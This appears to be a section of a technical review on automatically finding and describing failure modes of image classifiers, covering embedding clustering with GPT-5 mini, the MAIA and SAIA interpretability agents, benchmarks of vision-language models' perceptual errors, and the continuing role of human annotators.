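Alblas and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, wanted to speed up the checking of classifiers for defence. Their method subtracts a class's average embedding from each image's embedding, so the remainder should reflect the surroundings more than the object. It then clusters the results and gives ten images from each cluster to GPT-5 mini, which describes what they share in up to five words.

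The researchers first tried the method on 887 photographs of 93 dog breeds. Their classifier labelled 90% of the photographs correctly. The method found nine clusters but left 469 images, or 53%, outside all of them. Judging by the published accuracies, about half of the errors were among the images outside the clusters. The descriptions were mostly accurate. The researchers checked the leading words for eight of the clusters, and the words fitted between 79% and 100% of the images.

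It is less clear that the clusters revealed any failures. The worst one had an accuracy of 71%, and its description mentioned cluttered backgrounds and low resolution. But it contained only 14 images, four of which were misclassified. A random group of that size would have at least four errors about 4% of the time, so with nine clusters, such a result would turn up by chance in roughly 30% of searches. None of the clusters would have passed Barlow's coverage threshold.

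The instructions to GPT-5 mini may also have shaped the descriptions. The instructions were to describe similarities that might make a classifier fail, with lighting, angle and occlusion as examples. GPT-5 mini described the dogs in snow as "occluded" and "low-contrast", although the classifier got 94% of them right. A crowd worker might have answered such a leading question the same way.

The method did better on faults the researchers introduced. They added artificial rain, snow, blur or black areas to every dog photograph, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 38%. All the images then fell into three clusters: one for rain and snow, one for black bars, and one for blur and a different kind of blackout. The descriptions mostly matched, but GPT-5 mini called the last cluster "indoor", although many of its images were not taken indoors.

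Military images were harder. In 289 pictures cut from three videos of the war in Ukraine, the clusters largely followed the videos. One consisted almost entirely of poor footage from the second video, and the classifier got only 44% of it right. This cluster most needed an explanation, but its description, "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", omitted image quality. Combining three military datasets produced 22 clusters with overlapping descriptions.

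Alblas and colleagues conclude that such methods can't yet replace human analysts but could help them find and prioritise errors. They suspect the military results were weak because the models describing the images had seen few such vehicles in training and because the vehicles' surroundings varied little. The experiments don't separate these two causes. The lack of variation would affect any method, because surroundings that never change can't explain why some images fail.

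### Agents that run their own experiments

A description based on one look at ten images is only a hypothesis, so some systems let a model test its ideas. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, in which GPT-4V writes and runs small programs to investigate another network. MAIA can retrieve the images that most activate a unit, generate or edit images, and record the network's response. To limit confirmation bias, it can get a description of an image from a new instance of GPT-4V that has no access to the earlier experiments.

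The researchers compared MAIA with human experts who had the same tools. Both described artificial units whose true behaviour was known, and crowd workers judged which description was closer to the truth, preferring MAIA's 53% of the time. Against an older program that only captions the images that activate a unit most, the experts won 83% of comparisons and MAIA won 73%. MAIA therefore probably performs similarly to the experts, but may not equal them.

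MAIA also helped repair a classifier of four dog breeds, each typically shown against its own background in training. From 50 informative units, it chose 22 that seemed to respond to the dog regardless of background. A classifier using only these was right on 83.7% of images with the backgrounds switched, up from 73.1%. Choosing 22 units by a standard statistical method gave only 75.7%, so MAIA's experiments helped beyond just reducing the number of units.

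Rott Shaham and colleagues asked MAIA to find weaknesses in an ImageNet classifier, and it identified only broad categories of failure. They say that people still have to check MAIA's work for conclusions drawn from small samples, confirmation bias and faulty images. Its image generator sometimes failed when asked to leave something out, such as the flag from a flagpole, and might have the same trouble with a purse without a buckle. They told MAIA to replace an attribute instead of removing it when editing existing images.

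A successor called SAIA, described in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025), adds a test of its own conclusions. After the agent decides which attribute a classifier relies on, a separate language model writes prompts for images with and without that attribute. If the classifier's scores for the two sets of images don't differ enough, the agent looks at the exceptions and starts again, for up to ten rounds. Its conclusion might change from "teddy bears in educational settings" to "teddy bears with a child playing".

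The researchers built 130 classifiers with a planted reliance, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores away from beaches. A language model judged SAIA's descriptions closer to the truth than those of three simpler methods about 60% of the time, a modest lead over the 50% expected from equal methods. In ten further classifiers with two planted attributes each, the lead was clearer:

| Planted rule | SAIA found both | MAIA found both |
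|---|---|---|
| Both attributes needed | 80% | 0% |
| Either attribute sufficient | 20% | 0% |

SAIA probably stops once it finds one sufficient attribute, so an engineer who has an explanation that works should still look for a second. PRIME's exhaustive search has the advantage here because it doesn't stop at the first result.

Applied to existing networks, SAIA found that CLIP scores teachers higher when they are in classrooms, and that the object detector YOLOv8 scores pedestrians higher when they are at crosswalks. These results show that the models rely on context, but not that this reliance causes failures, so someone still has to count the errors on real photographs.

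MAIA and SAIA used GPT-4V and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have long since overtaken both, so an agent built on a current model would probably do better. Better image generators would also help, since replacing MAIA's generator with a stronger one improved its descriptions.

### How far to trust the describing model

Even the best current models make surprising mistakes about pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

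One question is how many coffee mugs have no steam rising from them. Like the problem of the missing buckle, it requires noticing an absence. However, Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one model had already failed, so the error rates for ordinary descriptions are probably lower.

Performance also varies widely between skills. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which covers 21 perceptual abilities, no model scored above 45.3% on recognising text in images. Eight models had all failed 62% of the counting questions before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra, a newer model from OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 abilities but trailed another model on colour, which matters when deciding whether a feature means "pinkish animal".

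A model may be a better annotator than a person when a failure depends on how far away an object is. *FlowBench* (2026) tested models and people on distances and positions in scenes. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 85.6% of questions about whether objects lay within a given distance, compared with 71.3% for people. The comparison is rough because the model and the people answered different subsets of questions.

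Engineers generally can't rely on a model to identify where its own descriptions are weak. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) asked models to predict their own accuracy on different kinds of question. These predictions identified the harder of two kinds in only 52% of pairs, or 58% to 68% with other example questions. The average accuracy of the other models identified the harder kind in 94% of pairs.

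Taking a vote among several models is of limited use because they often fail for the same reason, like crowd workers who share a misreading. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause, and perception accounted for 53%. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason.

### Where people are still needed

A tagging model is the obvious choice for naming everyday attributes in tens of thousands of images. It uses the same vocabulary throughout, and an engineer can use it to apply a description to new images within minutes, which the participants in Johnson and colleagues' study could not do. People should instead check the tags that matter. For each failure mode, an engineer could have someone label about 100 images that the classifier got right and 100 that it got wrong, without telling them which is which. If the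 tagger makes more mistakes in one group than in the other, the apparent failure may come from the tagger.

Specialist images need more human work, as the word "portable" and the undescribed military footage show. Even outside specialist fields, researchers still judge automatic methods against a standard set by experts. In *GH-ESD*, a language model proposes failure patterns for object detectors and a vision-language model checks them against regions of the image, but the benchmark for this task consists of expert-annotated failures.

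People also still have to choose what to fix. Li and colleagues designed SAIA to report what a classifier relies on and let practitioners judge whether that reliance is harmful. Relying on a laboratory to recognise a scientist might be harmless in a photo album but unacceptable in a hiring tool, so practitioners cannot determine the harm from experiments on the classifier.

Some attributes, such as a particular texture of stitching, have no common name, so a tagger's vocabulary may not cover them. One of Barlow's features may still respond to such an attribute. An engineer could put both tags and features into the same decision tree, and annotators would then have to interpret only the features that separate the errors better than any tag does.
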